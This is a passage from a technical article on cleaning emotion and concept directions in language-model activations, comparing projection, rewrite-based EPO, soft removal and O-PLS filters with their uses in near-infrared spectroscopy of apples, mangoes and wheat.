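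The number of components that the 50% rule removes also depends on the size of the largest one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the shares of variance for every layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from 65,705 activations. The first component explains 5% of the variance in the embeddings (the token vectors that enter the first layer), about 93% in the early middle layers and 6% after the final normalisation. Its share never exceeds about 5% in untrained copies of the model, so training produces the dominant component. Based on these shares, the 50% rule would remove one component in most layers, at least 12 in the embeddings and at least 22 after the final normalisation.

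The same rule can produce quite different corrections. In the Qwen models, it removes one dominant component and leaves topic and style untouched, because all the other components together account for less than 1% of the variance. In a model or dataset without a dominant component, it removes many moderate ones. The large gains in the Qwen models are therefore weak evidence about what the projection did in Claude.

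### Why the sentiment probes did not improve

The projection made a large difference to single directions but none to speak of for the probes, whose accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. A fitted probe can cancel a dominant component by itself. Suppose two of its inputs are

s₁ = y + 10q
s₂ = −y + 10q

where y is the sentiment and q is the amount of the dominant component in the text. If y and q vary equally, each score by itself is almost entirely q. But the labels lead the probe to the weights 1 and −1, and s₁ − s₂ is exactly 2y. The heartbeat cancelled in the same way in the brain recordings. With eight emotion scores, the probe gives up one combination of them to cancel q and still has plenty left. A fixed direction supplies only one score, so there is nothing to subtract from it.

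A geometric measurement by Khan and colleagues supports this. They calculated how much of the sentiment direction's squared length lay within the space spanned by all the emotion vectors. For film reviews, it was about 50% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one, with or without cleaning. For tweets, cleaning raised it from 59% to 67% in the smaller model and from 57% to 63% in the larger one. Together, the raw vectors therefore contained most of the same sentiment information as the cleaned ones, but each raw vector pointed mainly in other directions.

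There may also have been less to cancel in the sentiment experiments. The emotion vectors came from bare comments, but the sentiment experiments placed each text inside a chat template. The template put other tokens before the text, so the average over the text may have contained little or none of the massive activation. In that case, the raw directions would have done no harm in the sentiment probes, even though they failed to detect emotions in bare comments.

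Either way, a probe that works equally well before and after cleaning doesn't show that the raw directions were clean. Anyone who plans to use a single vector for detection or steering has to test that vector.

### A modest change in Gemma

Hollowell's replication is much closer to the original. It used the same 171 emotions and 100 topics, averages from the 50th token, and the 50% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories for it. The replication studied the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B (before any training as an assistant), and its main results come from layer 31 of 46.

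The projection there removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance, which Hollowell also gives as "a Frobenius-norm ratio of 0.43". The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With the 171 vectors stacked as rows, the removed part has 0.43 times the norm of the raw matrix, and therefore 0.43², or about 18%, of its squared norm. Overall, the cleaned vectors keep √0.82, or about 91%, of the original length, as a single vector would if it were 65° from the nuisance subspace. Individual emotion vectors may have lost more or less.

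The 18% is clearly more than chance would predict. Gemma's activations have 4,608 entries, and projecting k components out of a random vector removes k/4,608 of its squared length on average. The averages of 500 dialogues have at most 499 components, so removing all of them from a random vector would remove only 11% of its squared length on average. The greater overlap between the emotion vectors and the neutral components could mean that the raw vectors contained nuisance variation, that the neutral components contained some emotion, or that emotion and nuisance variation overlap in the model itself. The percentage alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

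To see whether the change was for the better, we need an outside standard. Hollowell computed the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors and compared them with human ratings from 1977, which cover 45 of the emotions. The first component should follow valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and the second should follow arousal. The correlations were:

| Comparison with human ratings | Raw | Cleaned |
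|---|---|---|
| Valence, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Arousal, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Valence, embeddings only | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Arousal, embeddings only | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31, cleaning slightly improved both correlations. The gains are small compared with the uncertainty from having only 45 emotions (the 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85). But the raw and cleaned vectors cover the same emotions, so the difference between their correlations is probably more certain than either correlation. In the embeddings, cleaning improved the correlation with valence more but lowered the correlation with arousal by about a third. Perhaps some words that mark arousal also vary between neutral dialogues, so the projection removed part of the concept. With correlations this low, the drop could also be due to chance.

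Sofroniew and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 in Claude, and the first component explained about 27% of the variance between emotions in both models. But Hollowell counts only valence as replicated, because arousal matched the second component only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions. Random subsets of 27 emotions gave a median correlation of 0.43. Cleaning doesn't explain the arousal match, since it also appears in the raw vectors at layer 31. Overall, the Gemma results agree with the remark that the main findings in Claude hold without the projection.

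The cleaned vectors still had obvious problems at the level of single tokens. Hollowell ran them over 47,274 documents and found the token where each vector scored highest. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers were the digit in "NAME_1", which replaces a person's name in one anonymised dataset. A patent for a combustion engine was among the highest-scoring passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". In 148 of the top documents, the emotion's own word appeared in the text, but the highest score fell on that word in only nine of them.

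The 52.6% is a minimum, because Hollowell didn't judge whether the remaining peaks, on words with content, were related to the emotion. But 200 random directions peaked on non-conceptual tokens 66% of the time, so extreme scores tend to fall on such tokens whatever the direction. A peak on a name's digit may be legitimate if the model stores information about a person at the token that stands for them. For every emotion, the vector scored at least one standard deviation higher on its own stories than on ordinary text.

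Hollowell gives no peak-token figure for the raw vectors, so we don't know whether cleaning reduced the problem. We would expect it to help only a little, because the neutral components came from averages over whole dialogues, where differences between a digit and a word mostly cancel. Those differences then contribute little variance and may not be among the components removed. To target them, we would need to compute the components from activations at single tokens of neutral text.

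### Replications without a raw comparison

Other groups have applied the projection without reporting what it changed. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for lawyers to practise questioning witnesses, and used emotion vectors to track changes in a witness's demeanour. They extracted vectors for 23 emotions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and projected out the components that explained half the variance of 250 neutral stories. On new stories, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average. They describe this as an improvement "after denoising", but they compare it with the rank of 12 expected by chance, not with the raw vectors. The result shows that the cleaned vectors carry information about emotion, but the raw vectors may have carried it just as well.

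Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using only nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. Forty averages have at most 39 components, and the leading ones depend heavily on which stories were chosen. The first component of the cleaned vectors still correlated well with human valence ratings, with peaks between 0.72 and 0.83. The correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, but reached 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's. The arousal results therefore depended heavily on the text used to find the directions, and cleaning didn't make up for the difference.

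A blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeated the procedure at full scale on Llama 3.1 8B. The cleaned vectors identified the implied emotion, out of 12 options, in nine of 12 short scenarios that didn't name it. Most of their scores also rose or fell as expected when a number such as a drug dose changed. Some of the reported cosines fall outside −1 to 1, so they are probably dot products, which could favour emotions with longer vectors.

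When steering Claude, adding the vector for "blissful" to the description of an activity made the model choose that activity more often, and adding "hostile" made it choose it less often. In Llama, only three of 35 emotion vectors moved the choices in the expected direction. The effects were very consistent but had the wrong sign, with a correlation of −0.96, compared with +0.85 in Claude. The post's explanation is that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which pulled the average down. The projection could also have contributed, because adding a projected vector lowers the nuisance. An earlier run with 30 emotions had the right sign in all ten cases tested, so the reversal may depend on details of the set-up. Steering with the raw vectors as well would show whether the projection contributed.

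### Removing the main components of the emotions themselves

Neutral text is useful because the concept is absent from it. Yong, Chang and colleagues instead look for nuisances in emotional text, which is riskier. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, had a model answer the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a given emotion. The difference between the two average activations is the *emotion shift* for that scenario. As they describe the method, they then

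1. subtract each emotion's mean shift from its individual shifts,
2. pool the results for all emotions and project out the leading principal components,
3. take the first principal component of what remains for an emotion as its direction.

The aim is to remove variation between scenarios, such as topic and narrative style. But the mean shift for an emotion is the difference of means, which is the usual estimate of the concept direction. Suppose the shift in scenario i is

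Δᵢ = yᵢ a + nuisances

where yᵢ is the strength of the emotion in the answer. Subtracting the mean leaves (yᵢ − ȳ) a plus the variation in the nuisances. If every answer is equally emotional, yᵢ − ȳ is zero and a is gone before the projection starts. If some answers are more emotional than others, a survives as variation in strength, but step 2 removes it if that variation is large. Kuli's experiment with angry and happy voices ran into the same danger. A principal component also has no sign, so something else has to determine whether adding the final vector makes an answer sadder or less sad.

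Yet the vectors seem to work. At the highest steering strength, the average emotion score from an AI judge rose from 69.5 to 84.2 out of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B, and Yong and colleagues report that ablations support the purification steps. But their plot of the purified shifts shows a separate cluster for each emotion, which suggests that the actual computation differs from the description. After step 1 as described, each emotion's shifts average to zero, and a projection can't change that, so the clusters should all have the same centre. Separate clusters would make sense if they had subtracted a mean over all emotions instead.

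A small change would avoid the problem. We can use the centred shifts only to find the scenario components, U, and then project those out of the mean shift:

ṽ = (I − UUᵀ) Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the emotion's mean shift. The concept direction then stays in the calculation from the start, and the sign is no longer arbitrary. The projection could still remove part of a if the answers differ a lot in emotional strength, so it would help to choose answers that the judge rates as about equally emotional.

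## Estimating the nuisance from repeated measurements

The components of neutral text show which directions vary most, but not what makes them vary. Chemists can often measure the effect of a nuisance directly, for example by recording the spectrum of the same apple at different temperatures. The apple's sugar content stays the same, so any change in the spectrum comes from the temperature, apart from noise. *EPO-PLS external parameter orthogonalisation of PLS* (Roger, Chauchard and Bellon Maurel, 2003) introduced *external parameter orthogonalisation* (EPO), a correction based on such repeated measurements.

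### Warming the same apples

EPO has five steps:

1. Measure a small set of samples several times, changing only the nuisance.
2. For each sample, subtract its first spectrum from its later ones, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix D.
3. Find the principal components of D and make the first k of them the columns of a matrix B.
4. Project these directions out of the calibration spectra with P = I − BBᵀ.
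5. Fit the calibration again on the projected spectra.

Step 1 does not require knowing the samples' sugar content or even their exact temperatures, so a few dozen extra spectra can correct an existing calibration made at one temperature. As before, new spectra do not need to be projected.

In *Développements chimiométriques pour améliorer la robustesse des mesures spectrométriques appliquées aux agro-procédés*, Roger (2005) averages the spectra of all the samples at each temperature before taking differences, so q temperatures give at most q − 1 directions. Roger also skips centring, the usual first step of a principal component analysis. If warming changes every apple's spectrum in the same way, the mean difference is the temperature effect, and centring would remove it.

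Without correction, a temperature change of 20 °C changed the estimated sugar content by about 8 degrees Brix (roughly, percentage points of sugar). This error was about as large as the difference between the least and the most sugary apples in the thesis, which all lay between 10 and 18 degrees Brix. After EPO, Roger and colleagues found a bias of at most 0.3 degrees Brix.

In the thesis, the calibration used 80 apples at a constant temperature, the nuisance directions came from 10 apples at eight temperatures between 5 and 40 °C, and the test used another 10 apples at the same eight temperatures. Removing four of these directions reduced the typical error from 4.68 to 0.52 degrees Brix. Among other changes, warming shifted a water peak at 760 nanometres and a sugar peak at 915 nanometres. The nuisance directions therefore overlapped with the sugar signal, but enough of that signal remained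 after the removal for an accurate estimate. The test included only temperatures that had been used to find the nuisance directions.

### Why the sample has to stay the same

In the mixture model, two measurements of one sample differ by

h′ − h = (z′ − z) b

plus noise. The terms m and y a cancel, whatever y is. If we move a frightening story from land to sea, the difference is (1.6, 0.8) − (−0.4, 0.8) = (2, 0), which is 2b. A calm story gives the same result.

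Comparing different stories doesn't work as well. In the unbalanced data, stories at sea are also more frightening, so the comparison gives (1.3, 0.4) instead of b. As we saw earlier, projecting out that direction reverses the sign of the confound. It also removes more of the concept than projecting out b does.

Mishra, Roger and colleagues (2020) found something similar with mangoes in *Two standard-free approaches to correct for external influences on near-infrared spectra*. They calibrated on fruit from one season and tested on fruit from another, which averaged over one percentage point more dry matter. They used *transfer component analysis*, which finds components on which two sets of spectra have similar distributions. It uses no reference values from the new season, so it can't separate a seasonal effect from a real difference in dry matter, and it removed some of both. Its error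 was 1.49 percentage points, compared with 2.25 without correction and 1.28 with a method that used the reference values. But for mangoes measured at two instrument temperatures, transfer component analysis had the lower error, 1.11 compared with 1.26. Ignoring the analyte is less risky when both sets contain similar amounts of it.

### Other ways to obtain the differences

Roger, in *Orthogonal Projections in the Row and the Column Spaces*, describes one recipe for a whole family of methods, which differ only in how they fill the matrix D. Most of them have an obvious counterpart for text:

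| Method | What supplies the differences | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| External parameter orthogonalisation | The same samples with the nuisance changed | The same passages, rewritten |
| Transfer by orthogonal projection | The same samples on two instruments | The same passages in a model before and after fine-tuning |
| Dynamic orthogonal projection | New samples, minus calibration spectra with the same reference value | Passages from a new source, minus older ones with the same concept label |
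| Independent interference reduction | Samples with almost no analyte | Neutral text |

(Orthogonal signal correction, which the next section covers, finds the nuisance from the labels instead.)

*Independent interference reduction* uses the spectra of samples without analyte directly, rather than subtracting one spectrum from another. Because these samples contain only nuisances, Gujral (2011), in *Subspace Correction Methods in Multivariate Calibration*, fits the method into the same scheme by treating the reference as zero. The neutral-text projection is therefore closest to this method, though the projection centres the data first.

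*Dynamic orthogonal projection* is useful when nobody can measure the old samples again. For each new sample with a known reference value, it averages the calibration spectra, giving most weight to those with nearly the same value. This average estimates the spectrum the new sample would have had under the old conditions. The rest of the procedure is the same as in EPO.

Roger tested it on fermenting wine. The alcohol calibration came from a fermentation at 25 °C, and the test fermentation rose to about 33 °C. The uncorrected readings were about half a percentage point too low at the start and a full point too low at the warmest stage. Five reference measurements during the fermentation were enough to correct both errors. After the first measurement, the error was almost always below its laboratory level.

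The method is harder to transfer to yes-or-no labels. Two wines with 8% alcohol have the same y, but two stories labelled "frightening" may not be equally frightening. If the new stories are more frightening than the old ones, the differences contain some of a, and the projection removes part of the concept.

### Removing only part of the nuisance

Full projection is a poor trade if the nuisance hardly varies, because it costs just as much of the concept. Suppose the nuisance is uncorrelated with the concept and contributes variance s along b, which has length 1, and each entry of the activation has independent noise with variance n. The covariance of everything except the concept is then

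Σ = s bbᵀ + n I

The linear score with the best ratio of signal to noise uses w ∝ Σ⁻¹a, which has the same form as Sadeghi and Becker's probe directions. Chemists call this approach *generalised least squares*. Here the inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/n) (I − s/(s + n) bbᵀ)

which we can check by multiplying it by Σ. Therefore

w ∝ a − s/(s + n) (a · b) b

This *soft removal* changes nothing when s is zero, and w approaches the orthogonal projection as s grows. Setting s = 9n removes 90% of the overlap. In the running example, this gives w = (0.06, 0.8), and flipping the nuisance then moves the score 9% as far as flipping the concept does.

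The next table gives the variance, in units of n, of the resulting estimate of y in the running example. The variance includes the error that the nuisance causes.

| Nuisance variance | No removal | Soft removal | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5n | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| s = n | 1.36 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| s = 9n | 4.24 | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| s = 100n | 37 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

Projection is worse than doing nothing when the nuisance variance s is no larger than the noise variance n. It helps only when s exceeds n/sin² θ, where θ is the angle between a and b. That threshold is 1.56n here, but it would be 33n at an angle of 10°.

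Soft removal is at least as good as either alternative if s describes the texts we will use the probe on. If the new texts are all much longer than the old ones, the nuisance variation that soft removal leaves in becomes a systematic error, and projection is safer. Soft removal also removes only part of a confound. For example, with s = 9n it changes (1.1, 0.8) to (0.11, 0.8), which still responds to the nuisance 16% as strongly as to the concept.

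In practice, chemists estimate Σ from repeated measurements and multiply every spectrum by Σ^(−1/2) before they calibrate. Martens, Høy and colleagues (2003), in *Pre-whitening of data by covariance-weighted pre-processing*, describe this as making the instrument "blind" to certain interferents. With s = 9n, the scaling shrinks the component along b to 32% of its size. A difference of means computed from scaled activations and then applied to scaled activations involves the factor twice, which leaves 10%. Gujral uses

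(DᵀD/(N − 1) + α² I)^(−1/2)

for N differences, where the user chooses α. A very small α gives the projection, and a very large one gives no correction.

Because the scaling is invertible, a probe fitted without a penalty can undo it, so its predictions stay the same. Soft removal therefore changes differences of means and penalised probes, but does not affect ordinary least squares or unpenalised logistic regression.

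This also limits a recent proposal for ground wheat. Emptying a sample cup and refilling it with the same wheat changes the spectrum because the grains lie differently. An earlier column in the magazine Spectroscopy removed this effect by requiring the calibration vector to be perpendicular to one measured difference between the spectra of two packings. Spectroscopy's *Whitened Repack Invariance* (2026) extends the method to several differences and first scales the spectra by a covariance matrix estimated from repacked samples.

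The extension to several directions is useful. But the scaling cancels in ordinary least squares, so with one direction the new method gives the same calibration as the old one. An example in the column suggests that scaling would make the calibration depend less on a wavelength that repacking disturbs, but this can't happen with ordinary least squares. The scaling does matter for partial least squares, which the column also covers. The only numerical result is a 16-fold drop in the variation between six simulated packings. A large drop was likely because the simulation contained only two kinds of disturbance, both of which the correction removed. The column proposes a test on 31 real wheat samples but doesn't report one.

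Soft removal has little or no advantage over hard removal in comparisons on real data. In *Orthogonalization Approaches for Data Preprocessing with Pharmaceutical, Petrochemical and Remote Sensing Applications*, Wise, Shaver and Gallagher predicted the drug content of tablets, which ranged from about 150 to 240. The typical test error was 3.35 with scatter correction alone, 2.40 with EPO added and 2.16 with soft removal added. In two of Gujral's experiments, on glucose and on moisture in corn, the errors of the best soft and hard corrections differed by at most 0.5% of the range of reference values.

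### How many directions to remove

If k is too small, some of the nuisance remains. If it is too large, the later components of D are mostly noise, and removing them can also remove some of the concept.

Roger chose k, the number of directions to remove, without using any sugar values. The eight spectra of one apple form a group, and a statistic called Wilks' lambda measures how well the groups separate. As the projection removes the effect of temperature, each apple's spectra move closer together and the statistic rises. It rose quickly up to k = 4 and then levelled off, so Roger used four. This rule detects leftover nuisance more reliably than damage to the analyte signal, because apples differ in more than their sugar and could remain easy to tell apart after the projection had removed much of the sugar signal.

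Mishra and colleagues instead chose the k with the lowest prediction error on a separate tuning set. This accounts for both risks, but it requires reference values under the new conditions. Gujral points out that a tuning set large enough to be reliable defeats the purpose of a method meant to save measurements. A poor choice of k can be worse than no correction. In Gujral's glucose experiment, removing two directions increased the prediction error, while other choices of k reduced it.

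The directions can also be checked on samples that were not used to find them. Gujral had spectra of ten wheat samples, each measured on 31 instruments. Three directions found from two of the samples accounted for 98% of the variation between instruments in the other eight. So the instruments differ in only a few ways, which are much the same for every sample. Directions that fail this check probably describe peculiarities of the samples used to find them.

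### When simpler corrections do as well

Roger also compared EPO with simpler methods on the same apples, using only wavelengths from 826 to 955 nanometres. Errors and biases are in degrees Brix:

| Correction | Typical error | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| Adjust the estimate using the measured temperature | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Calibrate on ten apples at all eight temperatures | 0.72 | 0.54 |
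| Select wavelengths that temperature hardly affects | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| EPO | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Every method removed most of the error. Selecting wavelengths did as well as EPO, and adjusting the estimate left a similar bias but a larger total error. The wider calibration was at a disadvantage because it used only ten different apples, while EPO also used the 80 from the original calibration.

Adjusting the estimate requires knowing the temperature of each new fruit. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate threshold for each text format, which is easy if the format is known. Wavelength selection is harder to adapt to language models, because individual entries of an activation have no fixed meaning.

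EPO was not the best method in every comparison. In *Robustness of partial least-squares models to change in sample temperature*, Acharya, Walsh and Subedi calibrated on sucrose solutions at 15 °C and tested at 35 °C. EPO left some bias, and so did soft removal, although it had the lowest error once they had subtracted the bias. The best method overall was a *repeatability file*, which adds differences between spectra of the same sample to the calibration data, with a target of zero. This reduces the calibration's response to those differences without necessarily eliminating it.

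Adding a few spectra of the same solutions at other temperatures also made the calibration robust, as long as there was at least one for every 125 spectra at 15 °C. Gujral proves that without noise, adding such data gives the same calibration as projecting out the nuisance. With noise, the two differ because the extra spectra have little effect on a least-squares fit if the ordinary spectra greatly outnumber them. The strength of a projection doesn't depend on the size of the original dataset.

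Sun, Subedi and Walsh (2020), in *Achieving robustness to temperature change of a NIRS-PLSR model*, found that EPO did best on whole mangoes. They used 1,392 fruit samples for calibration and 660 for validation. For fruit measured at three temperatures, EPO reduced the error in predicted dry matter from 1.43 to 1.05 percentage points. For a wider calibration, they recommend measuring at least 2.4% of the samples at different temperatures, about three times the share that was enough for sucrose. Bias correction was the only method that didn't reduce the error that remains after the bias is subtracted, but this is only weak evidence against it, because subtracting a constant can't reduce that kind of error.

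The wider calibration is also the simplest alternative for a probe. We can add rewritten passages to the training data, each with the label of its original, and check that there are enough to affect the fit.

### Rewriting the same passage

To apply EPO to a language model, we need passages in which the nuisance changes but the concept stays the same. A writer, or another language model, can rewrite each passage to change only its length, style or format. Klein's edited reviews were rewrites of this kind, used to test whether probes responded to a nuisance. EPO would use such rewrites to compute the correction.

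A reasonable design starts with passages like those on which we want to use the direction, half with the concept and half without. For each passage, we request versions that differ in one property at a time:

| Property | Versions | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100, 200 and 400 words | Events, tone, format |
| Style | Plain, formal, conversational | Events, length, format |
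| Format | Prose, dialogue, numbered list | Events, wording where possible, length |

We should compare these versions with one another, not with the original. A rewriting model tends to use certain wording, and subtracting a human original from a machine rewrite would include the effects of that wording in D. It also helps to request two plain paraphrases of each passage. These are the equivalent of repacked wheat, because they show how much activations vary when only the wording changes.

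The rest follows the chemists' procedure. We record activations at the same layer with the same averaging rule, take differences within each passage, average them over passages and find their uncentred principal components. We should set some passages aside to choose k. We should again leave the first tokens out of the averages because of their massive activations.

Language models need more passages than chemists need apples, because rewriting a passage also changes many details at random. Suppose these random changes are five times as long as the nuisance effect and nearly at right angles to both a and b, as random vectors in a large space usually are. Averaging over N passages divides their length by √N. Projecting out the estimated direction then leaves a fraction

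(25/N) / (1 + 25/N)

of the original response to the nuisance. With 100 passages, 20% remains. With 1,000 passages, it is about 2.4%.

A more serious problem is that a rewrite can change the concept. Warming an apple briefly doesn't add sugar, and a refractometer can confirm this, but we have no such guarantee for text. A frightening story may stop being frightening when rewritten as a numbered list. A formal version of an angry message may replace short sentences and exclamation marks with "considerable dissatisfaction", and may really be less angry. Whether those exclamation marks are style or part of the anger depends on what we want the direction to measure, much as with arousal in the angry voices.

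In the mixture model, if the rewrite changes y as well as z, the differences point along b + εa, where ε is the change in y per unit change in z. Projecting out this direction leaves a response to the nuisance with the opposite sign, as with b + ra earlier. Here it is −ε times the response to the concept. Suppose the longer versions are also more frightening, by a tenth of the difference between a calm and a frightening story. After the projection, the score falls with length a tenth as strongly as it rises with fear. Collecting more passages doesn't reduce this error, because it is the same in all of them.

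Length can cause this error even if readers find both versions equally frightening. Suppose a writer expands a 100-word story to 200 words by adding neutral description. If the model represents fear mainly at the frightening sentences, the average over the passage now contains about half as much fear. For a story that started with one unit of fear, the difference between the versions then includes −0.5a. To detect this, we can average the differences separately for frightening and calm passages. If the two averages differ mainly along the concept direction, the rewrite has probably diluted the fear. We could then ask the writer to extend the frightening sentences in the same proportion as the rest.

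For changes that readers do notice, raters can score the concept in every version without knowing which version they are reading. We can then discard pairs whose scores differ or, to keep more data, fit

h′ − h = (z′ − z) b + (y′ − y) a

to all the pairs. This separates the two effects if the rewrite changes the concept more in some passages than in others. If every longer version is more frightening by the same amount, the fit can't separate a from b, for the same reason as when every frightening story takes place at sea.

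Rewrites can't remove a nuisance that nobody thought to vary, but neutral text may capture some of these nuisances. Researchers who use both rewrites and neutral text should combine the two sets of directions into a single matrix B.

For steering, the differences are also useful because they estimate the length of b as well as its direction. Suppose 40% of the texts with the concept are numbered lists, compared with 10% of the texts without it. The difference of means then contains 0.3 times the average change from prose to list. Subtracting that amount removes the confound and keeps the concept's own component along b. In the running example, (1.1, 0.8) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8), which is the encoding direction a. This works even if every text with the concept is a list and no other text is, which label regression can't handle.

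## Filters that use the concept labels

Rewriting passages and collecting neutral text take extra work, but the concept labels already exist. Chemists have long used the equivalent of these labels, the reference values, to decide what to remove from a spectrum. Wold, Antti and colleagues (1998), in *Orthogonal signal correction of near-infrared spectra*, pointed out that ordinary corrections for scatter and baselines may also remove information about the analyte. Their alternative, *orthogonal signal correction* (OSC), removes only variation that is uncorrelated with the reference values. Trygg and Wold (2002), in *Orthogonal projections to latent structures (O‐PLS)*, introduced a variant based on partial least squares (PLS).

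For a language model, such a filter would remove variation that is uncorrelated with fear and keep the rest. It would also keep any confound, because a confound correlates with fear in the training data.

### How the filter works

In a patent application, Trygg and Wold (2003), in *Orthogonal signal projection*, set out O-PLS step by step. Let each row of X be one activation minus the overall average, and let y be the list of labels, also minus their average. One round goes as follows:

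1. Find the direction whose scores have the largest covariance with the labels, w = Xᵀy / |Xᵀy|. For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference of means scaled to length 1.
2. Score every text along it, t = Xw.
3. Find how the activations vary with that score, p = Xᵀt / tᵀt.
4. Take the part of p at right angles to w, which is p − w, and scale it to length 1. Call it wₒ.
5. Score every text along wₒ, tₒ = Xwₒ, and find how the activations vary with this score, pₒ = Xᵀtₒ / tₒᵀtₒ.
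6. Replace X with X − tₒpₒᵀ.

Each further round removes another component. To filter a new activation h (also centred), we subtract (h · wₒ) pₒ. OSC can remove any large variation that is uncorrelated with y. *Some theoretical properties of the O‐PLS method* (Verron, Sabatier and Joffre, 2004) explains that O-PLS is more restrictive because it removes only the uncorrelated variation that would otherwise get into a PLS component.

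In the running example, w points along (1.1, 0.8), the confounded difference of means, and wₒ points along (0.8, −1.1). A text's score along (0.8, −1.1) is 0.8z − 0.4y, or 0.8(z − 0.5y). Since the correlation is 0.5, the best linear guess at z from y is 0.5y, so z − 0.5y is the part of the nuisance that the concept doesn't predict. Removing it turns ya + zb into

y (a + 0.5b)

Every frightening story now has the activation (1.1, 0.8), whether it is set at sea or on land. The filtered data look clean but still contain the confound, which can no longer be seen.

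### Why the difference of means stays the same

This happens with any filter that removes scores uncorrelated with the labels. For O-PLS,

tₒᵀy = wₒᵀXᵀy = |Xᵀy| (wₒ · w) = 0

and therefore

(X − tₒpₒᵀ)ᵀy = Xᵀy − pₒ(tₒᵀy) = Xᵀy

If n₁ texts have the concept and n₀ lack it, Xᵀy is n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) times the difference of means. The difference of means on the training data therefore stays the same however many components we remove. Equivalently, a score uncorrelated with a yes-or-no label has the same average in both classes, so the filter subtracts the same vector from both class averages.

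O-PLS therefore can't correct a confounded steering vector, and neither can OSC if it works as intended. Wise and colleagues warn that some OSC algorithms remove factors that are not quite orthogonal to y. Removing these factors can change the difference of means, but there is no reason for it to move towards a.

For a probe, we also filter the new activations, which does change the score. In the running example without noise, the score of a filtered activation along (1.1, 0.8) is proportional to y and no longer depends on z, but ordinary least squares on the unfiltered activations gives the same result. If each entry has noise with variance 0.25, both approaches give a probe along (0.275, 0.8), and flipping the nuisance still changes the score 34% as much as flipping the concept.

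The patent application also describes a use for the part that the filter removes. If we give the filter labels for an unwanted property, the part it removes contains no variation correlated with that property. In the running example, if we use the nuisance labels and keep the removed part, the activations become (y − 0.5z) a, the same residuals that label regression gave us. The filter can therefore recover the encoding direction, but only if we have labels for the confound.

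### What chemists gained from these filters

The patent application claimed better predictions. The 2002 paper claimed only that O-PLS gave a simpler model of wood-chip spectra "with preserved prediction ability". *An investigation of orthogonal signal correction algorithms and their characteristics* (Svensson, Kourti and MacGregor, 2002) compared six algorithms on simulated and real data. None gave a significant improvement over PLS on the raw data.

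For O-PLS, there is a mathematical reason. *PLS post-processing by similarity transformation* (2005) reports that O-PLS predictions are identical to those of ordinary PLS. Kemsley and Tapp (2009), in *OPLS filtered data can be obtained directly from non‐orthogonalized PLS1*, showed that one extra calculation after an ordinary PLS fit produces the filtered data. Each O-PLS component just reduces the number of PLS components needed afterwards by one. A fitted calibration can already cancel variation unrelated to y, as the sentiment probes did with the dominant component in the Qwen models.

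In their survey of filters, Wise and colleagues judge that OSC and O-PLS don't improve prediction but that EPO and soft removal do. This makes sense when EPO and soft removal use repeated measurements, because those contain information about the nuisance that the calibration data lack.

The remaining possible benefit is interpretation. Worley and Powers (2015) argue in *A sequential algorithm for multiblock orthogonal projections to latent structures* that O-PLS models are easier to interpret. They demonstrate this on simulated data with one predictive component and one unrelated component, whose scores were orthogonal. This is the case r = 0 in our example. The filtered activations are then ya, so the filter isolates the encoding direction, but only because the data were balanced.

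Wise and Shaver (2013) questioned the claim in *Are O-PLS Models Really More Interpretable?* In the earlier slides by Wise and colleagues, O-PLS made a regression vector for simulated gasoline easier to read, but they admit this was partly because they knew what the spectra should look like. They expect interpretation to be much harder when the signal in each variable can be positive, negative or zero, as it can in an activation.

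The invariance proof raises a further doubt about whether the filter is needed. After O-PLS, chemists usually fit PLS with a single component, whose regression vector points along Xᵀy, and we could compute that direction from the raw data without any filter. This vector may look more like a pure spectrum than an ordinary regression vector does, because it estimates a + rb, while the ordinary vector is a detecting direction.

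In *The O-PLS methodology for orthogonal signal correction*, Indahl (2017) finds "fundamental misconceptions" in the original justification of O-PLS and related filters.

Boulet and Sabatier removed up to 40 or 50 components from each of four sets of spectra. After enough removals, what remained of the spectra became multiples of a single shape, and a regression on one wavelength predicted about as well as PLS on all wavelengths. This required removing 5 components for grapes, 7 and 15 for two competition datasets, and 40 for apricots.

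The common shape can't in general be the net analyte signal, although they equate the two. If all the filtered spectra are multiples of one vector and Xᵀy hasn't changed, that vector must point along Xᵀy. In the running example it is (1.1, 0.8), whereas the net analyte signal is (0, 0.8). The filter and regression together do use the direction of the net analyte signal to score a new sample. Without noise, the score is the sample's dot product with (0, 1.25).

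### When the filter has seen the test labels

Activations have thousands of entries, but researchers may have only a few hundred texts. Suppose we randomly label 100 texts, half of them 1 and half 0, and record their activations, which have 4,096 entries each. Some combination of entries will fit these meaningless labels exactly. If we remove enough O-PLS components, the texts labelled 1 all end up at one point and those labelled 0 at another.

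A classifier trained on 80 of the filtered texts would then get the other 20 right every time, because the filter has already used their labels. If we had fitted the filter to the 80 training texts alone, accuracy on the other 20 would be about 50%. We therefore need to refit the filter to the training texts in each round of cross-validation. Wise and colleagues call it "totally misleading" to apply OSC before cross-validation, and report that people often do so.

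Other filters can overfit too. On the tablet data from the previous section, a hard-removal method called extended least squares reduced the calibration error from 3.33 to 2.40 but raised the test error from 3.35 to 4.58.

### Removing variation within a class

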